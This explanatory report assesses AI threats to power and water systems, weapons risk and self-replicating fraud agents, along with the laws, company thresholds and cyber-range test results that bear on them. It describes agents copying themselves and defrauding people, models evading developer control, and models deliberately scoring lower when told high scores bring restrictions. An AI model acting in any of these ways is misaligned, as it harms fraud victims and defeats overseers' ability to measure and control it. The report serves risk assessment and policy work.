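# Catastrophic AI threats: critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and self-replicating scam agents, and how seriously they are assessed

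## The three scenarios and the terms needed to judge them

Catastrophic AI threats are ways artificial intelligence could cause, or help someone cause, mass deaths, the loss of services a country depends on, or enormous financial damage. Three come up often in arguments for restricting advanced AI. Attackers might use AI to shut down power or water systems. Someone might use it to build a weapon of mass destruction. An AI program might copy itself from one computer to another and fund itself through fraud. The evidence for the three differs a lot in kind and quality, and people who argue about them often mean different things by "risk".

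The three scenarios mostly involve *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers run many of these on their own servers, where they can monitor how customers use them. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. An *agent* is an AI model set up to pursue a goal over many steps using software tools. A *safeguard* is a measure that limits what a model will do, who can use it or who can obtain its weights.

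### The scenarios

*Critical infrastructure* means systems whose failure endangers public safety or the economy, such as power, water and hospitals. Much of it depends on *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment, as opposed to the office computers that handle email and bills. In the infrastructure scenario, a state or criminal group tries to shut down such a service, using AI to do skilled work that would otherwise need a team of specialists. The harm is the outage and its consequences, such as a hospital without power or a city without clean water.

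The weapons scenario concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (*CBRN*) weapons. It usually involves a small group or a lone person who has the intent to cause harm but lacks the training. AI fills the role of an expert colleague, explaining the science and helping when something goes wrong. Deaths could range from a handful to as many as a pandemic causes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with advisers from over 30 countries, records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

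In the scam scenario, an AI agent defrauds people, spends the money on computing power and uses that power to run more copies of itself. This copying is called *autonomous replication*, which means that an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. Gen Digital, a security company that sells protection against scams and is therefore an interested party, describes the fraud part of the scenario, in which agents run entire scams without a human scammer. Each theft may be small, but the damage comes from the number of victims and from the fact that shutting down one copy leaves the others running. In that last respect the agent resembles a *computer worm*, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself.

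Writers cite these scenarios as reasons to act before anything has happened. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* warns that AI may speed up science so much that weapons of mass destruction become easier to create before anyone knows how to keep them in check. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that most accounts of AI escaping human control are too vague to act on, and so leave the impression that governments can wait for clearer signs. It sets out a more specific route, predicting that states will want autonomous cyber weapons aimed at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening those services is a strong form of coercion, and that some state will field one before testing it properly. It proposes steps against proliferation, research into ways of disabling such an agent, and non-digital backups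 for essential services. Both arguments assume that the damage would arrive before the remedy. The case for adopting safeguards now also depends on how likely the damage is and what the safeguards cost.

### Misuse and loss of control

*Misuse* is harm done by a person who deliberately uses AI to cause it. *Loss of control* is harm done by an AI system acting in ways its developer or user did not intend and cannot stop. Bengio and colleagues use the second term only for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Published lists of AI dangers usually classify each scenario as one or the other. For example, *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024) puts bioweapons and cyberattacks under "bad actors" and deceptive AI under "rogue AI".

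A self-replicating scam agent could arise with or without malicious intent. A criminal could build and release one. A security researcher quoted in Raconteur had not yet seen self-replicating malware that criminals could "fire and forget", but believed they were working towards it. A business could also give an agent a budget and the goal of making money, without meaning any harm, and the agent could turn to fraud and rent servers because doing so helps it reach that goal. In Scientific American, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn expects agents to pursue assigned goals in unforeseen ways "more and more", and says there is currently no known cure. An expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considers criminals the more immediate worry, since a frontier model is far too large to spread across networks as a small worm does. That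 is a fair point about frontier models, but it applies less to small open-weight models.

An incident can also combine the two routes. A forum post, *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, points out that a malicious person could supply the computing power to start an agent that could not yet sustain itself, and that the agent might then keep itself going. Similarly, in Dubber and Lazar's scenario, a state deliberately builds the weapon and then loses control of it. The label may therefore change partway through an incident, and the useful safeguards change with it. For example, a developer can close a criminal's account, but that does not stop a copy running on a stranger's computer.

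### Uplift and marginal risk

*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they already had, but the word is not used consistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that definitions contradict one another. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI safety institute focuses on bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the word for the improvement of one model version over another. To interpret a claim of "significant uplift", a reader therefore needs to know who improved, at what, and compared with which tools.

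*Marginal risk* is the risk an AI system adds to what would exist without it. The idea in its present form comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who wanted to know how much danger open-weight models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
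2. Describe the risk that exists already, without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study could still be right about the danger, but could not establish by itself that open models had increased it.

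They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had had such tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the marginal risk from sexualised fake images of real people to be considerable, because the models made such images much easier for amateurs to produce and good defences were hard to find. The judgement on software flaws dates from February 2024 and rested on the stated assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Anyone who repeats it today has to justify that assumption again, which is presumably the reason for the sixth step.

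The framework has limits, several of which Kapoor and colleagues list. It does not weigh benefits against risks, and it cannot assess dangers nobody has thought of. It covers only deliberate misuse, so it does not apply to a scam agent that escapes control. Others have since extended the framework beyond open models. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) applies it to cyberattacks that use frontier AI in general.

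Choosing the baseline is the harder problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers measure marginal risk against human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. When the baseline moves, each increase can look harmless while the total risk grows, a pattern the paper calls the "boiling frog". If every new model adds 10% to the risk left by its predecessor, ten releases multiply the risk by 2.6, though no single comparison shows more than 10%. Competitors' models are an especially unreliable baseline, because the second company to release a dangerous model adds little to the danger the first has already created. Google DeepMind's safety framework nonetheless allows the company to justify a release by that comparison, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety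 Frameworks* (2025). US aviation uses an absolute limit instead: failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. AI has no limit that definite, although laws and company policies do set thresholds. In November 2026, almost three years after the original paper, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with a baseline.

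### Attempts, success and harm

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. For attacks it helps to split the likelihood in two:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

Suppose that without AI, ten groups a year attempt some attack, each with a 1% chance of success, and a successful attack does 1,000 units of harm. These figures are invented and don't represent any particular threat.

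| Case | Attempts | Chance of success | Expected harm | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 1% | 100 | 10% |
| AI doubles the chance of success | 10 | 2% | 200 | 18% |
| AI multiplies the attempts by ten | 100 | 1% | 1,000 | 63% |
| Both | 100 | 2% | 2,000 | 87% |

Doubling the chance of success creates a marginal risk of 100 units, and multiplying the attempts by ten creates 900. Together they create 1,900, far more than the sum of the two, because the factors multiply. An experiment that measures only how much better people perform would detect the doubling but miss the larger effect of the increase in attempts.

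The effect of extra attempts depends on who makes them. In the table, the 90 newcomers are as able as the original ten. If they are instead amateurs with a 0.1% chance of success each, they add only 90 units, slightly less than the doubling does. So the prospect of AI letting far more people try is alarming only if AI also makes those people reasonably competent.

The scenarios also differ in which factors of the formula matter most. Fraud involves huge numbers of attempts and modest harm per success, so an agent that works around the clock mainly raises the number of attempts. Very few people try to build a weapon capable of mass killing, so the chance of success matters more there, as does whether AI tempts new people to try. The formula also leaves out how people react. A first success might prompt better defences, which would lower the chance of later ones, or it might inspire imitators.

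### What each kind of evidence can show

Knowledge tests are the easiest way to gather evidence. Researchers ask each model the same set of questions and mark the answers. The results show what information a model can supply, but they do not directly measure whether a person could act on it. If a model's training data contained the questions, its score will be too high.

Controlled trials with people come closer to measuring the chance of success. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, then compare their results. A well-run trial can show that AI caused the difference, which no knowledge test can. But *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that participants in the group without AI may still meet it in search results or use it after hours, and that performance may depend heavily on how well the study rewards effort. Trials can also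 be too small to detect an effect. If each group has 20 people and AI doubles the true success rate from 5% to 10%, the expected result is one success against two, a difference too small to distinguish from luck.

Researchers disagree about how strict the statistics in these studies should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends much stricter statistics than most fields use. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) takes nearly the opposite position. After trying out a protocol with volunteers, the team decided that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense here and that a study should describe how AI changes what people do, partly because no go-or-no-go decision depends on a single answer. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with company policies that require extra safeguards once a model crosses a set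 threshold. Description is a good way to learn how novices use a model, but a claim that the model gives them *no* help needs statistical support. Even a large trial covers only one model, one task and one type of participant.

Researchers use simulated networks to test AI agents that act without human operators. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for instance, added 17 difficult scenarios to its benchmark of autonomous cyberattacks. Unlike question-and-answer tests, these exercises can show that an agent can link many steps together, but they do not show how it would fare against a live organisation. Dubber and Lazar, who take the threat very seriously, concede that success in narrow, tidy contests does not represent the messiness of real networks.

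Records of real incidents are the only direct evidence of harm. They arrive late, victims and companies may not report what happened, and investigators often cannot tell how much AI contributed. Bengio and colleagues note that there is still little systematic data on how often most AI harms occur. An incomplete record is still informative about frequent events such as scams, but the absence of a rare event from the record is only weak evidence that the risk is low. A disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year has about an 82% chance of not happening in a given decade.

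For events that have not happened, assessments rely partly on forecasts. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a survey in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The survey counted either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, so the percentages are not probabilities of mass death alone. Such estimates are informed opinion, and they can be tested only if they specify an event and a date, as *The Agentic Clusterfuck* does in predicting a self-replicating AI worm outside the laboratory by July 2027.

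For a high test score to translate into real-world harm, someone has to want to do the damage, obtain the materials or access, carry out the physical or technical work and get past the defences. The score may not even indicate marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a model that accurately answers questions about dangerous pathogens when the same facts are already on the internet. Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" for the general problem that tests before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk after release.

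Tests can also understate the risk. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in some experiments they scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Users can modify an open-weight model after its release, so the developer may not have tested the version that causes harm.

Results that show little capability also go out of date. The 2024 paper cited two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Those studies tested the models of the time, and a year later developers could no longer rule out that their newest models would help novices. Agents have improved just as fast. According to Bengio and colleagues, the length of the tasks they can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a reassuring result from two years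 ago applies to agents that could complete tasks only roughly a tenth as long as today's agents can.

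## What counts as a catastrophe in law and company policy

A law against AI catastrophes has to define how much death or damage counts as a catastrophe and what part the AI must have played in it. Lawmakers in California, New York and Brussels have defined these differently, so one law can cover a scenario that another doesn't.

### California's vetoed bill

The California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as the bill was formally called, applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It defined "critical harm" as any of four things that such a model causes or "materially enables":

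1. Mass casualties from the creation or use of a CBRN weapon.
2. Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model either carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them.
3. Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, if a human who did the same would be committing a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence.
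4. Other grave harms of comparable severity.

All three scenarios fit the bill's definition of critical harm. The scam agent comes under the third item, because fraud is a crime that requires intent and its victims lose property. The bill put no number on "mass casualties". As a test of marginal risk, it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without a model covered by the bill. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also had to be able to shut their models down and had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

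Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not dispute the definition of critical harm. His main complaint was that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large one. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. But he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so the veto is weak evidence that he thought the dangers were remote.

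### SB 53 and the single incident

Exactly a year later Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but changed the burden on companies. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Unlike the earlier bill, it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller developers' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and need another law.

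The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a certain amount of harm. The line is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must also arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of these things:

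- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "including theft by false pretense".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Theft by false pretense means getting someone's property by lying to them, which is how most scams work, so the list covers the scam agent. It also covers the weapons scenario if the help is expert-level. The infrastructure scenario is only partly covered, because the definition does not mention critical infrastructure and counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a gang used a model at every stage of an attack on a power company, but its members chose the target and approved each step, the attack would fall outside the definition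 unless the model also escaped their control. SB 1047 would have covered that attack through its wording on precise instructions. The gap is large because most versions of the infrastructure scenario have human attackers in charge.

The statute excludes a model's output if the same information is publicly available in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model", so availability from a competitor's model is not enough. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not cover the runaway military cyber agent that Dubber and Lazar describe if the United States had lawfully built and used it.

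Legislators changed these definitions as SB 53 moved through the legislature. An analysis for the California Assembly describes an earlier version that set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A later Assembly analysis lists amendments that narrowed the bill, including an exemption for losses in share value and a smaller set of reportable incidents, some of which now count only if they cause harm. The second change affects self-copying agents, because stolen model weights or a loss of control now count as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is hurt. If an agent escaped, rented servers and stole $10 million without hurting anyone, its developer would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Under SB 1047, the escape of a model's weights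 counted as an incident even if no one was hurt, provided it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's SB 53, but it originally used a different one. An early version from the New York State Senate defined "critical harm" as 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". It did not require the harm to come from a single incident, and it barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*,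 copies SB 53's definition, including the single-incident requirement, and has no ban on deployment. Comparisons published before the amendments, such as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), give New York's threshold as 100 deaths.

New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states require a warning within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

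By late November 2026, the federal government had tried to override state AI laws but had not succeeded. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts, none of which is a statute: a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, a March 2026 White House legislative framework, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July.

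The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as pending in a House committee, could become a statute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's numbers and its single-incident condition, and adds cyber weapons to the CBRN list. According to the sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), this covers help with developing or releasing such a weapon if that help is not otherwise publicly available. That would close much of the gap for human attackers who use AI. The bill would also stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that in November Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, called for a version that leaves more protective state laws in place.

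### The European approach

The European Union's rules don't specify a number of deaths. Companies can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), that currently means models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

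CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents and threats to critical sectors as examples. The Code's appendix mentions attacks on critical infrastructure under cyber offence and self-replication under loss of control. It does not list fraud as a separate risk. The nearest heading is harmful manipulation, which covers distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

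Under the Code, a company that finds a risk has to reduce it to an acceptable level, but the company largely sets the criteria for "acceptable". This makes the Code better than the American laws at handling harms that are slow, spread out or unfamiliar, but it also allows two companies to comply while tolerating very different amounts of danger.

| Text | Status | People | Money | Single incident required? |
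|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed, 2024 | "Mass casualties" | $500 million, except for weapons | No |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | In force from January 2027 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Pending | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes |
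| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code under the AI Act | No number | No number | No |

### Company thresholds

SB 53 and the RAISE Act let large developers set their own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer has to describe these thresholds in a written framework and breaks the law if it does not follow that framework, so the framework's wording has some legal force.

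Company policies set capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, whereas the legal definitions describe damage. When a model reaches a threshold, the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. The comparison below uses the 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September). All three companies revise their policies often.

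| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Threshold | Under study | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Watched, no threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Autonomous replication | Checkpoint only | Under study | Dropped |
| Manipulation | None | Dropped | Threshold |

The companies' weapons thresholds are similar. Anthropic's lower threshold applies when a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a CBRN weapon. Its higher threshold covers help to state weapons programmes. The next version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, separates known chemical and biological weapons from novel ones. OpenAI's "High" level applies when a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological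 or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps the baseline from rising with each release. Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model gives people with low or medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", which is close to the formula for marginal risk but leaves a lot of room for judgement.

OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks is a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. Google DeepMind's is a model that can substantially help with high-impact attacks. Neither company has a separate threshold for attacks on power or water systems.

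Autonomous replication used to rank higher in company policies. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware, as a self-replicating scam agent would. The company removed that threshold in February 2025. Anthropic had replaced its own replication threshold in October 2024 with a checkpoint based on software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint prompts more testing but does not automatically trigger safeguards. OpenAI had tracked "model autonomy" since 2023, and in April 2025 it moved replication to a list of subjects for research.

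All three companies now put more weight on whether a model can automate AI research. There is a case for this, since a model that speeds up AI development could make every other danger arrive sooner. But the new thresholds are a poor substitute for the old one on self-replication. Renting a server and deceiving strangers probably takes much less skill than an AI researcher's job, so a model could carry out the scam scenario while staying well below the research threshold. All three companies have signed the EU Code, which still requires them to consider self-replication.

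OpenAI's framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The dollar figure is at least a hundred times SB 53's threshold. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm would also be new compared with existing risks and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Fraud is unlikely to meet any of these conditions.

### Four hard cases

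A computer worm can cost billions of dollars and kill almost nobody, as NotPetya did in 2017. Whether such a worm counts as a catastrophe under SB 53 depends heavily on who launches it. A worm that people write with a model's help and release themselves is not an unsupervised cyberattack by the model, however large the losses. If a frontier model launches the attack alone, the losses must still exceed $1 billion in damaged or lost property. The statute includes intangible property, so wiped data should count, but lost sales and overtime for repair staff might not. A worm that costs companies $3 billion could therefore fall short if only $800 million of that is ruined equipment and data. SB 1047 used the term "damage", which is easier to meet, while OpenAI's measure would not class even a $10 billion worm as severe.

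SB 53 is harder to apply to small frauds. Suppose an unsupervised agent and its copies take $1,500 each from a million people, for a total of $1.5 billion. The campaign exceeds the law's threshold if it counts as one incident, but not if each theft is a separate incident. The statute does not define "incident". A lawyer could argue for a single incident because one release of one agent caused all the losses, or for a million because the agent or its copies deceived each victim separately, perhaps months apart. The law covers this type of crime, but its single-incident condition may exclude the most likely way of committing it on a large scale. SB 1047 and the early New York bill had no such condition and would have added the losses together.

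An attack that shut down a city's water treatment for several days and led to boil-water notices, but killed nobody and cost tens of millions of dollars, would fall below every American threshold, including the vetoed one. The EU's fastest reporting deadline might not apply either. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that companies have two days to report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, and a disruption is hard to call irreversible if the water is safe again within a week. A separate five-day deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches. It is reasonable not to call such an outage a catastrophe, but it would be a valuable warning, and a developer in California would probably have no duty under SB 53 to report its model's part in it.

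The remaining case is an accident with no malicious user. SB 53 covers some of these, such as when a model evades control or commits fraud on its own initiative, but it does not cover plain incompetence. For example, a grid operator might let an agent balance the electricity supply, and the agent might misjudge the load and black out a region in winter, killing 60 people. The deaths would exceed the threshold but fall outside the definition, because the agent had not attacked anything, committed a listed crime or escaped anyone's control. SB 1047 might have covered the case through its clause on gross negligence or its catch-all for other grave harms. The EU Code fits the case best, because signatories have to consider the risk of major accidents whether or not anyone meant harm.

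## Attacks on power, water and other critical infrastructure

Most of the attacks on power and water that governments have disclosed so far were about the size of the city water outage described above, or smaller. An attack would be catastrophic if it caused a physical disruption so long or so widespread that the usual stopgaps ran out. Hospital generators hold fuel for a few days, towns can truck in drinking water, and neighbouring utilities lend each other crews. These stopgaps keep working through a one-day outage in one city but would fail during a month without electricity across a region, and people would then die of cold, dirty water and illnesses that hospitals can normally treat.

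News stories about infrastructure hacks also cover much smaller events. Stealing a water utility's customer records does real harm but doesn't interrupt the water supply. A blackout of a few hours is a physical disruption, but most people recover by the next day. The length of an outage depends largely on whether the attackers damaged equipment. Staff can often reconnect a substation within hours, but replacing a large custom-built machine can take more than a year.

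### From the office network to the machinery

A company that runs a power station has office computers and, usually on a separate network, operational technology. The operational technology includes small rugged computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which open valves, start pumps and read sensors. An attacker who steals an employee's password typically gets into the office network and still has to find a way into the operational one. There may be no way in if the company has separated the two networks properly.

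An attacker who reaches a plant's controllers still needs to know how to wreck the plant. Every plant has a different mix of machines, some of them decades old, and the attacker has to know what changing a value will do to the water or steam at the other end. The title of Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) names this knowledge as the main obstacle. The makers of Stuxnet, the worm that damaged uranium centrifuges at an Iranian site, had to know that site in great detail. Many plants also have separate safety systems that shut a process down when pressure or temperature leaves the safe range, and some of these are mechanical, so software cannot override them. Staff can often run the equipment by hand as well, if the utility has kept enough people who remember how.

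AI lowers some of these barriers more than others. A language model can supply specialist knowledge about almost any make of equipment, but it has no effect on a mechanical relief valve or on an engineer who drives out to a pumping station. According to Help Net Security, the security company Kaspersky expects that the know-how industrial firms now type into public AI models will eventually help their attackers. This prediction assumes that the know-how will appear in the models' answers to other users.

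Attackers can sometimes disrupt infrastructure without reaching the operational side. In May 2021 criminals infected business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel up the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution. Drivers queued for petrol, although no one has shown that the criminals reached the pipeline's controls.

### What attackers managed without AI

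Two cyberattacks on Ukraine's power grid provide the best baseline. On 23 December 2015 attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies, after spending months inside the companies' networks. Engineers went to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours, but the companies lacked some of their automated controls for much longer. On 17 December 2016 attackers hit a single transmission substation and cut about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity supply for roughly an hour. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included both.

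Dragos, an industrial security company, concluded in 2019 that the attackers in 2016 had also meant to cause lasting damage to equipment, but failed because of mistakes in their own software. So a state agency with plenty of time and expertise managed only two blackouts that lasted hours. States could black out part of a country well before language models were useful to hackers. AI might allow more people to do it and make the blackouts last longer.

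In spring 2025, pro-Russian hackers tried and failed to disable a thermal power plant in western Sweden, according to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. A Swedish minister disclosed the attempt only in April 2026, so the public record is probably missing other attempts.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs the best-known tests of whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. Its researchers build a small simulated network, start an agent inside it as if the break-in had already happened, and record how far the agent gets along a planned route. One network, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's office systems. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a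 joint report with the institute's American counterpart, CAISI. The other network, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

No model had completed either network before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported the first successes on the corporate network, and UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported the first on the industrial network.

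| Model | Corporate network | Industrial network |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | Failed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | Failed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable closed models by August 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | Not in this assessment |
| Kimi K3, a Chinese model planned for open-weight release | 1 of 10 | Not in this assessment |

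The early failures on the industrial network were little evidence of the models' industrial skills, because both models got stuck on the office computers that came first. UK AISI warned at the time against concluding that Mythos Preview was bad at attacking operational technology, and a newer version of the same model did get all the way through soon afterwards.

With only ten attempts, a result of 3 successes is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A low rate also doesn't offer much protection if an attacker can try again. At 30% per attempt, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert someone. The test networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and their designers built in a route that works.

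Kimi K3's single success is in some ways more worrying than the higher scores, because its developer planned to release it as an open-weight model. On average it reached step 17 of the corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of June 2026. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone had given it access and told it to. Many small utilities presumably have networks like these. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability.

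Progress on shorter hacking tasks has been fast too. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later beat that trend. They completed nearly all the longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure their abilities properly.

Defended networks are harder to attack. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an academic set of more realistic test networks, found that models could complete a fair share of the attacks but were unreliable. They missed less obvious ways in, did well on one run and badly on the next, fell for decoys and left warning signs for defenders. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and classed it as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*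 (2026), with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before the release, but it is no longer safe to assume that a well-run office network will keep an AI agent out, so the barriers around the machinery matter more.

### Tests that involve industrial equipment

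*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, October 2026) reported that Frenos, a company that sells security testing for operational technology, asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems. The researchers gave the models an objective and information about possible targets, and the models had to work out the steps. The researchers ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in between 17.9% and 31.9%. The strongest foreign open-weight model scored 36.2% and the strongest American one 5.2%.

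These success rates are for plans on paper, and a plan that is correct in every step can still fail because a password has changed, an operator notices something odd or the plant doesn't match its documentation. If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 252, which is enough to trust the gap between 90% and 36%, but the gap between 36.2% and 31.9% could easily be chance. Frenos also withheld the models' names, so outsiders cannot check whether the low scorers lacked the skill or refused the task. The company has a commercial interest in alarming results. But it used a fairly simple set-up, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said that a better one might have raised the scores.

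Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reported in September that Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against the types of programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that water utilities use. This test bears more directly on the knowledge barrier than a simulated office network does, because the difficulty lies in the unfamiliar equipment. But a working plant differs greatly from a controller in a test, because other machinery, safety systems and people can interfere with an attack.

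Together, the tests show that AI is getting good at the parts of an attack that consist of knowledge and software. None measured whether an attacker using AI could keep a real service down for weeks.

### The attacks of 2026

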